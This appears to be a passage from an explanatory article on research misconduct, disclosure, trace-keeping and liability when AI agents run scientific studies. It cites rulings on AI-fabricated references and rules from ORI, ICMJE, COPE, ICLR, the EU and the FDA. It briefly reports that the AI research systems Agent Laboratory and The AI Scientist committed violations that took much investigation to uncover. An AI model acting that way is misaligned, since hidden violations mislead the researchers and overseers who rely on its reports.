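A trace could show that the agent picked the wrong run and that the scientist never opened the file. The scientist still has good reason to keep the trace. The institution must prove misconduct, but a researcher whose AI tool altered data must prove that it was an honest error, according to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, which summarises ORI's August guidance. Refusing to hand over records that the researcher claims to have also counts as evidence of misconduct. The university tells its researchers to keep every chat log. Ankura's *The Research Integrity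 Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance* notes that ORI itself doesn't specify which AI records to keep.

### What authorities have decided so far

No authority appears to have published a ruling on a result that an AI agent took from the wrong run. Published US misconduct findings of any kind are rare. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) received 713 allegations in 2024 and issued two findings in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Former Mount Sinai postdoc falsified images in grant updates, ORI says* (2026).

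The published rulings closest to an agent's error are about invented references. The University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* describes two from Denmark, where misconduct requires both an error that matters to the research and intent or gross negligence. In February 2025, the Danish Board on Research Misconduct considered a funding application with fictitious AI-generated references. The board called the references fabrication but found no misconduct, partly because the accused researchers had not written those sections and had followed their institution's rules for reviewing the application.

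Three months later, the board found that Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, had committed misconduct. The introduction to Bonde's manuscript contained ten fictitious passages and references, including a work by "John Doe". The board gave weight to how many there were and to Bonde's long experience. Bonde admits a mistake but disputes that it was misconduct, and has asked the board a second time to reopen the case, according to the University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling*. One argument for reopening it is that background references aren't data.

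US authorities haven't been entirely consistent on that point. In May 2026, NIH wrote that presenting non-existent references as real could be data fabrication. ORI's August guidance is narrower and treats invented references as possible fabrication only where they are themselves data, as in a literature review. An accuracy figure is a result, so the scientist with the pneumonia paper couldn't use this defence.

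Sweden's national board found misconduct in a doctoral thesis with 14 fabricated references, although the researcher denied using AI and blamed stress and reference software. Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis* reports that the researcher kept the degree. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that the board dismissed another case, about allegedly hallucinated references in a book by a professor of responsible AI.

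Swedish law, which Halmstad University (2025) quotes, also covers gross negligence. Misconduct is probably easier to prove under this standard than under the American one, because a serious lack of care may be enough even if nobody can prove that the researcher knew of a risk. A scientist who checked nothing would therefore be more likely to be found guilty of misconduct in Sweden or Denmark than in the United States. But the first Danish ruling suggests that following an institution's checking procedure can protect someone who didn't write the faulty text.

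Two Europe-wide documents supplement these national laws, but neither specifies how much carelessness counts as misconduct. The 2023 edition of the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity uses the same three categories of misconduct as the US rule. It also lists hiding the use of AI in drafting publications as an unacceptable practice. The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first issued in 2024, are not binding. They hold researchers responsible for what they produce with AI and ask them to name the tool and explain how they used it.

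### Who can be an author, and what authors must disclose

Journals and preprint servers largely agree that an AI can't be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, rules out AI authors because an AI can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. It requires authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper and to describe it in the text. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, takes the same position. The preprint server arXiv also refuses AI authors, and every person who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for its contents, however those were produced.

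Machine learning conferences differ in what they ask authors to disclose. NeurIPS's 2025 rules required authors to describe their use of a language model only if it was an important or unusual part of the method, which would include an agent that ran the experiments but not one that corrected the grammar. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any significant use and threatened to reject papers whose authors hid it. Its main conference also barred papers written purely by AI. ICLR's workshop chair, Yanan Sui, told Scientific American that journals and conferences usually can't detect AI-generated work reliably.

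A ban that organisers can't enforce gives people a reason to hide how much an agent did. Agents4Science 2025 removed that reason by requiring an AI system as first author, with people allowed as co-authors. The organisers wanted to find out what agents could do, so they had authors report on a checklist how much of the ideas, experiments, analysis and writing came from AI.

Disclosure rules can also be hard to apply, because AI may do anything from correcting punctuation to running the whole study. The University of Arizona refers its researchers to a scheme by David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini that makes disclosure mandatory when AI forms hypotheses, conducts experiments or analyses data, optional when it edits grammar, and unnecessary when it suggests a clearer word. A study run by an agent would meet several of the conditions for mandatory disclosure. ORI recommends disclosing any generative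 AI tool used in research or in preparing a paper, but disclosing that nobody checked an agent's numbers doesn't excuse publishing them unchecked.

### Should authors hand over the trace?

Nihar Shah presented the study of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist at the World Conference on Research Integrity in May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that the systems' violations took a lot of investigation to uncover. The paper behind the talk recommends that journals and conferences require authors to submit logs and code with AI-generated research. ICMJE, COPE, arXiv, NeurIPS and ICLR ask for descriptions of AI use, but none of them makes these records a general condition of submission.

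The time needed to read traces is one obstacle. If a conference received 20,000 papers with traces and a reviewer spent half an hour on each trace, reading them all would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Software could do a first pass, but people would still have to investigate its false alarms.

Traces can also contain patient records, passwords, unpublished ideas or a company's private prompts. Someone would have to remove these from thousands of steps without deleting the evidence a reviewer needs. Authors may not have a complete trace to submit. Ankura warns that AI records can be scattered across personal devices, outside platforms and temporary chat histories.

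A journal could avoid much of this by requiring authors to keep the trace and submit only its digital fingerprint. If someone questioned the paper, the journal would ask for the full trace and use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered it since submission. This wouldn't catch the false 91% before publication, but it would let an investigator see where the number came from. It also wouldn't stop an author from running an agent ten times and keeping only the trace with the best result.

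### Correcting the paper and punishing the author

A journal can correct a paper without waiting for a misconduct finding. COPE advises editors to consider a retraction when findings are unreliable, whether the cause is misconduct or an honest mistake. In the pneumonia example, the correct figure of 84% is below the existing method's 87%, so the main claim is false and a retraction is likely. If the existing method had scored 80%, the new method would still be better, and the journal could simply correct the number.

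Punishment depends on fault. After a misconduct finding, the US government can require supervision of a researcher's work or bar the researcher from federal funding for a time. The misconduct rule normally covers only misconduct in the six years before an allegation, but citing the false 91% in a new grant application can bring an older case back within the limit.

In Sweden, the employer can take further action, as when Halmstad University's vice-chancellor referred a misconduct case to the government board that decides on dismissing senior officials. Danish universities have their own committees on questionable research practices for less serious conduct, and Bonde's lawyer wants Bonde's case to go to one of them.

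### Who pays for a false finding?

Suppose a company believes the pneumonia paper and spends $2 million developing the method before discovering the mistake. Nobody has been injured, and the company would probably struggle to recover its money.

The scientist has a contract with the agent's developer, but developers' standard terms typically offer the service "as is", tell users to check the output, and limit damages to roughly what the customer paid. If the limit were one year's fees, a scientist paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400.

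The company could sue the scientist for carelessness, but courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate a purely financial loss unless the person who made the false statement had taken on some responsibility towards whoever relied on it. Anyone in the world can read a paper and lose money on it, whereas a faulty machine usually injures people near it. In a 1931 case about a careless audit, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The company would have a better claim if it had hired the scientist to do the study, or if the scientist had lied.

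The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to get compensation for physical harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms of use.

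If defective control software made a laboratory robot break a technician's wrist, the technician could claim compensation under the directive. The laboratory could not claim for a microscope smashed by the robot, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The company with the $2 million loss has no claim either, since only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may include some agents.

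Even an injury may fall outside the directive if it results from acting on false information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The court applied the previous directive, but the preamble to the new one states that information is not a product.

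By the same reasoning, a patient whose doctor relied on the pneumonia paper would probably have to sue the doctor or hospital for negligence. But if a company built the method into diagnostic software and sold it as 91% accurate, the software would be a product, and a patient whose pneumonia it missed could argue that it was defective.

### Evidence for approving a drug

Drug regulators can examine an agent's work before patients rely on it. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. This includes an agent that analyses the trial data for an approval. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't cover an agent that only suggests a candidate molecule.

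The company first states the question and what the AI will do to help answer it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the AI and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one FDA example, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and the company uses a model to decide which trial participants can go home without 24-hour monitoring. The risk is high because the decision relies mainly on the model and a mistake could kill someone. The company then plans and carries out tests suited to that risk, documents any departures from the plan, and decides whether the AI is good enough for the job.

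This procedure suits a model with a fixed task better than an agent that chooses its own analysis, because testing an agent on one analysis path doesn't show how it will behave if it takes another. But companies normally have to write the statistical plan for a trial's main results before they see which treatment each patient received. An agent could carry out that plan, and a statistician could repeat the analysis with separate code before the company submits the result.
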